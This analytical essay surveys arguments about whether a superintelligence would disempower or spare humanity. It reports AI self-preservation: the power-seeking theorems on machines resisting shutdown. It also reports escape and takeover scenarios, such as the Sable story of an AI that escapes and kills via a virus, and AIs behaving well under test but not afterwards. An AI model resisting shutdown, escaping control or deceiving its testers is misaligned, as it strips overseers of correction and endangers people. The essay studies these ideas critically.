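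Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in the 2012 paper that also named the orthogonality thesis. It holds that certain means help with "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Together the two theses suggest that we might predict what a superintelligence will do even if we don't know its final goals.

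Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns without feeling an urge to, because they want to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things. A machine might likewise protect itself without any fear of death. It might not even need to protect its own hardware, since software can copy itself. A copy with the same goal can pursue it just as well, so unplugging one computer might achieve very little.

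In a 2008 essay on global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for you, but that your body consists of atoms it "can use for something else". This slightly misdescribes the threat. All human bodies together contain less than a trillionth of Earth's atoms, so a machine could get far more material from the ground. People would die mainly because the machine would be using the planet they need to live. Bostrom later added that a machine might also have reason to get rid of people because they could threaten it, for instance by switching it off.

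### The power-seeking theorems

These arguments rested on examples until Alexander Turner and others tried to prove a version of them mathematically. In a simple case of their result, a machine must choose whether to let someone switch it off. Being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the machine choose among three others. We know nothing about what it wants, so we treat all four outcomes as equally likely to be the one it likes best. Staying on is then the best choice in three cases out of four. If staying on led to a million outcomes, it would be the best choice in all but about one case in a million. Even a machine that didn't value its own survival would therefore usually stay on, because most of the things it might want are available only while it is running.

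Roughly, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that if one choice offers all the options of another under different labels, and perhaps more, then at least as many ways of assigning a given set of scores to the outcomes favour the first choice as favour the second. The theorems don't require every outcome to be equally likely to be best. Suppose a machine can either be switched off or stay on and reach outcome A, B or C. If it gives being switched off a score of 10, A a score of 6, B a score of 3 and C a score of 1, it prefers to be switched off. But the same four scores can be assigned in 24 ways, and in 18 of them A, B or C gets the 10, so the machine prefers to stay on. The count is the same for any four different scores.

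Turner and colleagues also define the power of a situation as, roughly, the best score a machine could reach from there, averaged over many possible goals. If scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, a single option averages 1/2, the better of two averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4. In the small example, a machine that stays on therefore has more power than one that is off, whatever its goal.

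Turner and colleagues studied a larger case, the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but varying the scoring. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of different situations. Under most scoring systems, the best strategy therefore avoids the ghosts, although most of those systems look nothing like the real one. This result applies to a player that cares about its average score over an unlimited future. A player that gives more weight to early rewards might accept dying soon after getting what it wanted.

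Turner and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their proof. It covers only machines that always act optimally in a world with a finite number of states, which no real machine does. They wrote that they did not yet understand whether, when or why a machine that seeks power would disempower others, and only conjectured that such machines would gather resources at other agents' expense. They also noted that a machine's goal won't be random, because designers usually try to specify a good one.

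Later work removed the assumption of perfect play. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to any "retargetable" procedure, roughly one that can be directed at different outcomes by changing its settings. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), draws a conclusion about trained systems, but only "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. That is a strong assumption, because training can produce a system that gets high reward without optimising for it.

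### What the critics leave standing

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual argument treats several claims as one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The prediction of catastrophe needs a third claim, that many agents will pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. An agent could want some power without wanting that much, just as most people who want a pay rise don't want to rule the world.

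An indifferent machine has no such scruples, so the bank example doesn't apply to it directly. But the example shows that the danger depends on the machine's other goals as well as on how useful power is. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne similarly observe that a state seeking power need not destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about people who live elsewhere.

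Thorstad also has three objections to the theorems. First, the theorems mostly show that a machine would resist being switched off. That would make a machine hard to stop if it were already trying to disempower people, but it doesn't show that a machine would try to disempower them.

His second objection is that the number of outcomes doesn't settle what a machine will do once we group those outcomes by what matters to its goals. He imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that a machine can enter instead of being switched off, where it counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, it offers more options than the rest of the world, and the theorem implies that most reshuffled goals favour going in. We could then make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. Nobody believes this, because a sensible machine would treat counting one sheep as much the same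 as counting another.

Third, Thorstad argues that we learn little about a real agent by reshuffling its goals. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If the scores he gives those two acts were swapped, he would prefer robbery, but it doesn't follow that he narrowly escaped becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of reshufflings that would make him wicked, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be wicked. That likelihood depends on how he came by his values, and the same is true of a machine.

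This is the most damaging of the three, because it means the theorems can't be applied to a machine until someone explains where its goals come from. Thorstad's own explanation is more hopeful than the evidence supports. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave good moral reasons, but a model's knowledge of ethics doesn't show what would motivate a much more capable system with a real opportunity to do such a thing.

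J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that a machine's goals are random, and finds that much less follows than Bostrom thought. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia and asks which choices her desires would probably favour. He finds that she would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more options later. The first tendency arises because a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, and that average is seldom higher than the value of every other choice. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, intelligence, technology or resources.

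Gallow also argues that a useful means isn't always worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, building an empire first would just make you wait. Even her preference for having more choices need not lead her to seize power. In a reply to critics, Gallow pointed out that an option can offer more choices later but also leave more to chance, as a war against humanity might well do, and then this preference conflicts with her tendency to leave less to chance.

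Gallow's results depend on his assumption that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other. Real goals are more orderly. A machine that wants paperclips prefers any world with more paperclips, and steel and electricity help it in nearly every world. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* states the thesis for most goals that someone could describe compactly, which would rule out most of the desires in Gallow's model. Gallow answered such complaints by asking which probabilities his critics would use instead. That is a fair question, and replying that simple goals are likelier only partly answers it, since the goals that come out of training may not be simple.

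Some philosophers have questioned individual steps in the argument. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for a resource to "promote" a goal. On some accounts, a machine already 99.9999 per cent sure of delivering the milk has a reason to take over the dairy industry, because doing so would make it surer still. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author deny in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal is not failing at a goal it still has. Even if they are right, Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would still have its reason to avoid changing its goal.

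The thesis holds best for large, open-ended goals. A machine trying to get as much of something as possible, over a long future, always has a use for more energy and matter, unlike one that only has to get milk by six o'clock. The machine must also value people so little that its gain outweighs their loss. Turner has moved toward this view. He wrote in a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, that there was no good evidence that language models would become a threat to humanity without anyone setting them a large-scale task. He did worry about people giving AI agents such tasks and, much like Moravec, about competitive pressure to hand economic decisions to machines.

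Moravec's version also withstands the critics' objections because it doesn't require most machines to seek growth. Suppose that ninety-nine of a hundred equally powerful machines don't try to gain more, while the other doubles its holdings every year. If the others let it grow, after seven years it will have more than all of them combined. Moravec meant his law-abiding companies to prevent this, and a world that policed its machines well might succeed in doing so.

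### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the best-known current version of the argument in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives an AI goals that nobody chose, much as evolution did with people. Because they don't assume these goals are random, much of what Gallow and Thorstad say about desires picked at random doesn't apply to their argument. In their view, training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wants things, because persistence and planning help it succeed. It would be a strange coincidence if the best way to satisfy those wants involved keeping people healthy, happy and free. A superintelligence could also get rid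 of people, by means they might not understand, and would have reason to, since it could use the resources they live on and they might interfere with it or build a competitor.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that trained it. Sable needs people at first, because they run the power stations and factories. It releases a virus that gives them cancer, and the survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour while Sable builds machines to replace them. Sable uses humanity much as Gibson's Wintermute used its criminals, until the job is done.

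The authors think people would get only one try at making such a machine safe, because developers can study and correct its mistakes only until it becomes able to defeat humanity. The authors compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground as much as they like but can't bring back for repairs.

In her review, Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, made the best objection to this step. Yudkowsky's older arguments relied heavily on a very fast intelligence explosion. He and Soares wrote much less about it in the new book, but Collier argued that their case still needs something similar. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from machines nearly as capable as the dangerous one and use them to help with the work. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that their argument doesn't depend on speed, because there will still be a first time that a machine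 is able to overpower humanity, however slowly AI reaches that point.

They are right that there must be a first time. But an engineer who has flown a hundred slightly smaller probes is much better prepared than one who has flown none, and gradual progress in AI would provide similar practice. The comparison fails if the machine can tell a test from the real thing, because it may then behave well in every test but not afterwards. Collier's objection therefore makes the conclusion less certain but does not refute it. How much less certain depends on how quickly AI systems come to improve one another.

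The philosopher William MacAskill questioned the book's account of how goals go wrong. Unlike natural selection, he argued, developers can look ahead. They can put a model in unusual situations, see what it does and change the training if they don't like the result. He also complained that the authors move too easily from an AI with imperfect goals to one that would want to take over. An AI might have somewhat odd goals and still care about people, or prefer a safe bargain with them to a risky war.

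The first of these points is weaker for a superintelligence than for today's models, since nobody can arrange a test in which a machine could actually take over the world. The second is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to expect that training won't give a machine exactly the goals its developers intended, but training that comes close might leave it with some real concern for people. Even a little concern could be enough for the machine to keep people alive if doing so takes almost none of its resources.

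## Reasons a superintelligence might spare people

A machine with no concern for people might still keep them alive for its own benefit, as a farmer who feels nothing for cows may look after a herd. The oldest suggestion of this kind is that machines need people to maintain them.

### Dependence

In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, had read *On the Origin of Species* and applied it to machinery. He argued that people were breeding their own successors, and that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. The letter appears in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

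Butler claimed that life under the machines might be quite comfortable. People mostly treat their animals well because they depend on them, he wrote, and machines would depend on people to build, fuel and repair them. He therefore thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly". But he conceded that this would last only until machines could reproduce without help. Machines were already helping to make other machines, and people had every interest in making them better at it. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

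It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. In 1865 he argued in the same newspaper that machines are extra limbs of the human body and that treating them as a rival species is a mistake. He returned to the idea of evolving machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and he told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he had only wanted to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition.

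The proposition looks less absurd now, and its claim that machines depend on people still holds. If an AI killed everyone tomorrow, its power stations would run out of fuel or break down. It couldn't easily replace its chips either, because the most advanced ones are made with machines that have more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since the early 2000s, sometimes for weeks with nobody in the factory, but people still supply the materials and do the repairs.

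Companies are working hard to remove this dependence on people, much as Butler expected. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that once machines can reproduce labour, the economy could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". A superintelligence that still needed people could speed up automation or wait for companies to complete it.

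Even while a machine depends on people, that dependence protects them less than kindness would. A machine that needs engineers has no reason to feed anyone else, and Butler's comparison with farm animals suggests that even those it needs could be treated badly. People rely on farm animals for meat, milk and eggs, yet kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after a short life in a cage.

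### Trade

Even if machines could do every job better than people, they might still gain by trading with people, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 reports or assemble 100 toys, while a person can write one report or assemble one toy. The machine gives up ten reports for every toy it assembles, but the person gives up only one. If the person trades a toy for five of the machine's reports, the person gets five reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the machine gets a toy for five reports instead of ten.

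The economist Noah Smith makes a hopeful argument from comparative advantage. He argues that something, perhaps the supply of chips, will always limit how much work AI systems can do, so their time will be best spent on their most valuable work, which leaves other work for people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* describes and disputes this argument.

But the machine needn't pay much for that work. It could assemble the toy itself in 36 seconds, so an hour of the person's time is worth at most 36 seconds of the machine's. If machine time rents for $1 an hour, the person earns at most one cent an hour. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes more generally that the theory shows both sides gain but "says nothing about how the benefits are distributed". The price of machine time is also falling. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level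 of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Whether anyone can live on a cent an hour depends on the price of food. Machines might farm very cheaply, but they can't easily make more land. If the plot that feeds one person could earn $5 a day as a site for solar panels, a day's food would cost at least $5, and eight hours of assembling toys would buy less than a sixtieth of it. Comparative advantage implies only that people will do no worse by trading than they would on their own, which is little help to someone without land, who would starve on their own.

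Matthew Barnett put the argument into an equation in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y is the economy's output, A the level of technology, L labour, K capital such as factories and roads, and W land. The exponents determine how much each input matters. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If AI systems can do any job, building more of them amounts to adding workers. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c). When c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage, and a billionfold expansion cuts it to about an eighth.

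Better technology pushes wages up, and Barnett thinks it could outweigh the shortage of land for many years, but it can't do so forever. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

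The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more cheerful result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where computers can do all useful work and computing power grows without limit. A worker is worth the computing power needed to replace them, which caps wages but keeps them above zero. Average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, because total income grows more than enough to offset the fall in labour's share of it towards zero.

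Restrepo's model differs from Barnett's mainly in leaving out land, so people in it could always go on producing for one another. Barnett's version seems the better guide to a planet where machines compete with people for farmland. He points out, though, that low wages need not mean poverty, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. Anyone who owned the plot in the example could rent it out for $5 a day and stop assembling toys.

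So property would protect people more than work would, and property is only as safe as whatever enforces it. In the example, the machine gains at most a few cents a day by trading with the plot's owner, but could gain $5 a day by taking the plot. If seizing it costs less than that, a machine that cares only about its income will seize it. Yudkowsky gives a historical example in MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to the Europeans than anything its inhabitants could sell.

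In a world of many machines, property law might protect people. The machines would want protection from one another, and a rule that let them rob the weak could make the weaker machines fear for their own property. This is probably the best argument from self-interest for leaving people their land, but European colonization counts against it. Settlers had elaborate property laws among themselves and still denied other people their protection.

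### The price of sunlight

People who expect no trouble from superintelligence often say that space is so large that machines will have no use for Earth. Sunlight gives a rough idea of what sparing us would cost. The Sun shines in all directions, and Earth blocks only a small disc of that light. If R is Earth's radius, about 6.4 × 10^6 metres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 1.5 × 10^11 metres, then Earth's share is

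πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

That is all the light that machines would give up by leaving a gap for Earth.

Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would still need a motive to give up even a tiny share of its resources. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of that is $77. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but that doesn't mean he would send it to you. He might spend it on something he wanted or give it to a cause he cared about.

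Yudkowsky adds that the size of the solar system would hardly matter if a superintelligence wanted to keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But a machine with no interest in people would lose a little energy by letting sunlight through to Earth and get nothing in return.

A superintelligence might spare people if its goals were easily satisfied and it had all the energy it needed to meet them. Yudkowsky doubts that this would last. AI companies want systems that keep working on hard problems, so they would replace one that settled for too little. A system that avoided effort might also build another to do its work, and the second system might not stop at a few gigawatts of power.

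The Sun's mass may also be more useful to a superintelligence than its light. *On Eating the Sun* treats the Sun as a stock of material, since it contains nearly all the mass within four light years. The Sun will turn only about a thousandth of its mass into light over its whole life, so a machine that could use the rest would lose a great deal by letting it burn. The machine could instead give Earth an artificial lamp or move people somewhere else.

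### Would slight concern be enough?

A machine that hardly cared about people might still spare them if doing so took only a billionth of its resources. Nate Soares and Paul Christiano disagreed about this in 2023 in the comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares had set out to explain why a truly indifferent AI would destroy us. Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, thought Soares should have spent more time on whether an AI would be truly indifferent.

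Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Most of what it would lose by sparing people would come from expanding more carefully to avoid wrecking the climate, which he thought might delay it by about a month. Even a very weak preference for sparing people would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife and honouring gods that most of them don't believe in. He argued that minds tend to have messy collections of preferences, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at around 50 per cent, when others were talking as though it were 99.

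Soares agreed that an AI might well care a little about something rather like humans, but he doubted that this would save the humans who already exist. People trying to preserve nature might decide to remove the suffering from it and end up with a park that suited their own taste. Similarly, an AI with a slight fondness for people might replace us with improved copies. Soares thought that getting an AI to care about us even a tiny bit, in a way that lasted as it became more capable, was almost as hard as getting it to share our values completely.

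Christiano has the stronger argument about the resources needed to spare people, and Soares has a point about what the machine might care about. But concern for particular creatures is not especially unusual. People who rescue an injured fox usually try to return it to the woods rather than replace it with a nicer fox. An AI that learned about kindness from human writing would have encountered this concern for the individual far more often than a kindness that replaces those it is meant to help, although it might understand this value, like any other, without adopting it.

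A small fraction of a machine's resources can be a very large amount. A machine expanding from Earth could reach billions of galaxies, so a billionth of the total is at least one galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. If the machine values stars for the paperclips it can make from them, it will give up a galaxy for people only if it values them more than a hundred billion stars' worth of paperclips, which is more than slight concern. Christiano's argument that slight concern would be enough is much stronger if extra resources matter less to the machine as it gets richer, or if it sets aside a share of them for each thing it wants. Human beings are like that to some extent, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be.

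In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AIs took power against their developers' intentions. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80 per cent chance that a small motive would be enough, which gives roughly 70 per cent for both. After allowing for other causes of death, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent and expects about half of all people to die.

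The most useful part of these notes lists ways slight concern could fail. An impatient machine might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Several machines racing one another might each be unable to spare the time. Or a machine might care slightly but never act on it, as people and companies often neglect very small priorities. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was at most 10 to 15 per cent. That disagreement accounts for most of the difference between their forecasts, and neither of them has much evidence.

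### When people are a threat

Nearly all these estimates assume a machine that has already won. Before then, it could lose everything by leaving people alone. Soares points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival even if the people themselves were not. He thinks it would be easier for the machine to kill us than to build a surveillance system that clever people couldn't get around.

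Another participant in the discussion replied that guarding people would take little power. Even if the machines guarding each person used a hundred times as much power as the person's body, the total for eight billion people would be 80 trillion watts, about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. The superintelligence could also take control of the chip factories.

The argument that sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources is convincing for a machine that already has the Sun's output to draw on. A machine that has only just escaped from a company's data centre has far fewer resources, and people could still switch it off. Christiano thinks war between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because a few days' head start could decide who wins. He also thinks a weak AI might kill many people because it had no gentler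 way to secure its position. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could be deadly too, though an AI that needed human allies for a while might have reason to avoid killing.

### Good's rule and the suspicion of being watched

A superintelligence might behave better if it expected to meet something stronger than itself. This is the idea behind I. J. Good's Meta-Golden Rule, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. Vinge remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could never find where Good had published it. When he asked for help online, he found only related work on "metalaw", a proposed set of principles for dealing with extraterrestrials.

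The selfish case for the rule is weak if the machine knows its exact rank among other minds. If each mind could destroy the one ranked below it, the top mind would have nobody to fear, so it would gain nothing by following the rule. The next mind down would then have no reason to expect kindness from above, and couldn't earn any by being kind to those beneath it. The same reasoning applies to each lower mind, down to us.

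A superintelligence might spare people if it can't be sure that it is the most powerful mind. It might one day meet a much older civilisation from another star, or wonder whether its world is a simulation that someone stronger is running to see how it behaves. Christiano mentions that people who did manage to build a safe superintelligence could later simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that really had defeated humanity couldn't easily tell that it wasn't in one of these tests.

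Let p be the probability the machine gives to being in such a test, and s the share of the testers' resources that it would get for passing. If sparing people costs a billionth of its resources, and the testers are about as rich as it expects to be, sparing them pays when

p × s > 10^-9

If p is one in a million and s is one in a hundred, their product is 10^-8, ten times what the machine would give up by sparing people. The argument works even if the machine doesn't care about people at all, as long as it wants something the testers could give it.

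Almost any behaviour can be made to look sensible by imagining a simulator who rewards it. Other simulators might prefer the machine to expand as fast as possible, and it would have to guess which kind is more common. The plan also depends on some civilisations having succeeded where ours failed and wanting to use their resources to help strangers. One of Greenblatt's readers expected such civilisations to be so rare that they would have very little to offer. A machine that found proof that its world was real would also lose this reason for restraint.

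Soares calls one family of such arguments "mumbojumbo". He thinks it plausible, though, that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens who wanted them, but he expects the people themselves to be dead by then. This outcome might seem a little less bleak to someone who counts a running copy of a person as survival.

### The Culture's Minds

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superintelligent machines called Minds have no practical need of people but keep them anyway. Minds run the Culture's starships and artificial worlds, and in *Look to Windward* (2000) a single Mind looks after some fifty billion people. Nobody has to work, and there is no money, so people have nothing to sell. In *Excession* (1996), Minds spend much of their free time exploring imaginary universes with different physical laws, which they enjoy far more than anything in ordinary life, including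 people.

The Minds are nevertheless fond of people and take their rights seriously. In *Excession*, other Minds shun a ship and have given it an obscene nickname because it reads people's thoughts without permission. The Mind in *Look to Windward* still grieves for people it killed in a war centuries earlier, and has chosen to remember them although it could have forgotten.

In a 1994 essay, "A Few Notes on the Culture", Banks explained why the Minds behave this way. He accepted that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, but he thought designers could make this less likely, and that AIs might then agree to help with the aims of the civilisation they came from. He also gave the Minds a strong desire for experience, which plays roughly the same role for them as the need to feel useful does for the Culture's humans.

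In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, the Minds are kind because earlier generations made them so. Banks didn't claim that great intelligence leads to kindness, and he left out how anyone managed to make the Minds kind. That was a reasonable choice for a novelist, but it means the novels depict success without giving readers a reason to expect it.

Some readers find the arrangement humiliating and think the humans are pets. Butler would have recognised it as domestication. It is a generous kind, since people can leave whenever they like, but even machines that care about people may not let them decide very much. The Minds know far more than the humans and don't always disclose what they are doing. In *Excession*, a few Minds secretly provoke a war with a cruel alien species because they believe it will prevent worse suffering.

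### Which reasons require the machine to care

A wholly indifferent machine could have reason to spare people if it depended on them, gained more by trading with them than by taking their land, or feared that someone might punish it for harming them. It could also have reason to respect their property if other machines enforced property rights. Affection and slight concern are reasons only for a machine that cares about people, though in the second case very little care might be enough.

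A superintelligence might keep some people alive out of curiosity without valuing their welfare, as a biologist may find a parasite fascinating. But a few specimens could satisfy that curiosity, and so could good records. The machine might also want to run experiments on people. Those it kept alive for its own purposes could be worse off than if it had killed them, like the five people Ellison's AM keeps alive to torture.

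Sparing people would take relatively few resources, which strengthens any motive for doing so but isn't a motive in itself. This would matter most in the late period, when a machine had far more resources than it needed to keep people alive. Early on, machines' dependence on people protects them, because machines still can't run power stations and factories by themselves. The dangerous period comes in between, when a machine no longer needs people but still has reason to fear what they might do. A slight fondness for people, or a faint suspicion that someone is watching, might not be enough to protect them then.

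## Writers who accept or welcome replacement

Whether a superintelligence would spare people matters only if losing them would be bad. Some futurists and AI researchers expect machines to replace us and think we should accept this, or even be proud of it. Some value the machines for their own sake, while others think nobody can prevent the change or see it as the next stage of evolution. If the machines turn out to feel nothing, that would weaken some of these reasons much more than others.

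### Moravec's children

Hans Moravec thought robots might eventually price people out of food and land, but he didn't regard this as the end of humanity. In a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted by Elon University, the journalist Charles Platt suggested that superintelligent machines would bring about our demise. Moravec answered that they would be "a continuation of us", and would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes adults extinct.

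His reason came from evolution. He described progress as a form of it, because both select information and pass it from one generation to the next. He also thought people were badly suited to the world they had built. He told Platt that our Stone Age brains fit us for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but we live among millions of strangers and do jobs as unnatural to us as circus tricks are to animals. He thought "robot children" could be designed for the new conditions.

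The comparison with children fails in an important way, because parents grow old and die whether or not they have children. Robots that outbid people for farmland would cause deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

Moravec expected his heirs to have an inner life. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he described a robot that tries to make its owner happy, observes its own behaviour and concludes that it is being loving. He thought a rich enough mixture of such self-descriptions would come very close to human consciousness. A sceptic can reply that a robot might call itself loving without feeling anything. The argument from inheritance would then be much weaker, because encyclopedias also pass on human knowledge, and nobody would say humanity had survived if only encyclopedias were left.

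Moravec was also inconsistent about what people owe these heirs. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he suggested that humanity might produce a "worthy successor", but he had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage" until then, since engineers could build them to enjoy it.

He also offered the consolation that robots were more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are. An excerpt from his next book, printed with Blair's interview, describes a computer network that spreads through space and memorises everything it consumes. Whole living worlds, consumed without their inhabitants' permission, might continue inside it as simulations, and the inhabitants might never notice the difference. This would help people only if a simulation can be conscious and counts as the same person.

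### Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who ran an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, was much less confident of a good outcome. He had been writing about the subject since 1989, and he coined the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a godlike machine. In *The Artilect War*, he predicts that humanity will split over whether to build artilects. Cosmists will want to go ahead despite the danger, and Terrans will want to stop them, by force if necessary. A third group, the Cyborgs, will try to become artilects themselves by adding parts to their own brains.

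He based "godlike" on a calculation. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^4 connections that signal at most 10 times a second, which makes 10^16 signals a second. He thought that a hand-held device storing one bit on each atom could manage about 10^40 operations a second:

10^40 ÷ 10^16 = 10^24

The device would therefore be a trillion trillion times faster than a brain. But speed does not by itself make a machine clever or give it moral worth. De Garis himself wrote that the supercomputers of his day were close to the brain's speed but nowhere near as clever.

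The Cosmists' main argument depends on the worth of what they build. De Garis wrote that our preoccupations "seem pathetic" when human beings live about eighty years in a universe billions of years old, with perhaps a trillion trillion stars. The Cosmists argue that artilects could explore and understand the universe on its own scale, and that building them could be a religion for people without a traditional one. The other arguments he attributes to the Cosmists are predictions that artilects will be built, because curiosity is part of human nature, the robot industry will become too big to stop, and neither the American nor the Chinese military will let the other get ahead.

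The religious argument for building artilects has a serious problem if artilects feel nothing, because the Cosmists are the ones who feel the awe it appeals to, and that awe would end if the artilects killed everyone. Someone might still value knowledge of the universe that no conscious being possesses, but it would be hard to justify other people's deaths for its sake.

The Terrans' best argument is that by building artilects, the Cosmists would risk everyone else's life along with their own. De Garis expected the Terrans to conclude that killing a few million Cosmists was better than losing billions of people, and to strike first, before the artilects could defend themselves. The Cosmists would anticipate this and prepare. He predicted that the war would kill billions, partly by extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon, which is weak evidence about a hypothetical war. The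 Terran argument supports laws and inspections much better than it supports massacre, since killing millions of people to prevent a danger that may never arrive also treats lives as expendable.

De Garis often asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects even at the risk that they might wipe us out. The votes usually fell between 60/40 in favour and 60/40 against. People who attend talks on godlike machines are not a representative sample of the public, but the votes bear on Vinge's claim that competition will drive people to build dangerous machines, because convinced Cosmists would build them even without a rival.

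### Land's runaway capitalism

The British philosopher Nick Land argued that the process that replaces people began centuries ago. In his 1994 talk *Meltdown*, he described the Earth falling into a "technocapital singularity" as markets begin to manufacture intelligence, and said that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Land was teaching at the University of Warwick at the time. He later moved to Shanghai and became a leading figure on the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" right.

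Land argues in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that capitalism runs on positive feedback. Commerce stimulates industry, which stimulates commerce in turn, and the whole process speeds up. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm. In Land's account, capitalism has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". The economy here takes the role of the indifferent superintelligence, and people already live inside an early version of it.

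Land also rejects the orthogonality thesis. On his blog, he imagined someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. Land thought refusing it was self-defeating, because we trust nothing more than intelligence to guide us to the right thing, and because those who refuse eventually lose to those who accept. But Gandhi could look for a safer pill, or work out beforehand which of his values he most wanted to keep. And even if those who take the pill end up in charge, it doesn't follow that they should be.

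Philosophers call this last point the gap between "is" and "ought". Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* says that defenders of the orthogonality thesis and a rival group, who think that norms come from reasoning, both accept this gap, though the essay disagrees with both groups. Reza Negarestani, who belongs to the second group, is harsher. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he treats Land's position as the kind that "immunizes itself against reasons".

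Land argues that replacement is inevitable and that the most intelligent process wins the evolutionary contest. He never claimed that the outcome would be good for anyone, so his argument is unaffected if the machines feel nothing, but it also gives nobody a motive to welcome them. In Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, from October 2025, he said that we can't command the process but can "move with it". That may be good advice, but it doesn't explain why anyone should help to speed the process up.

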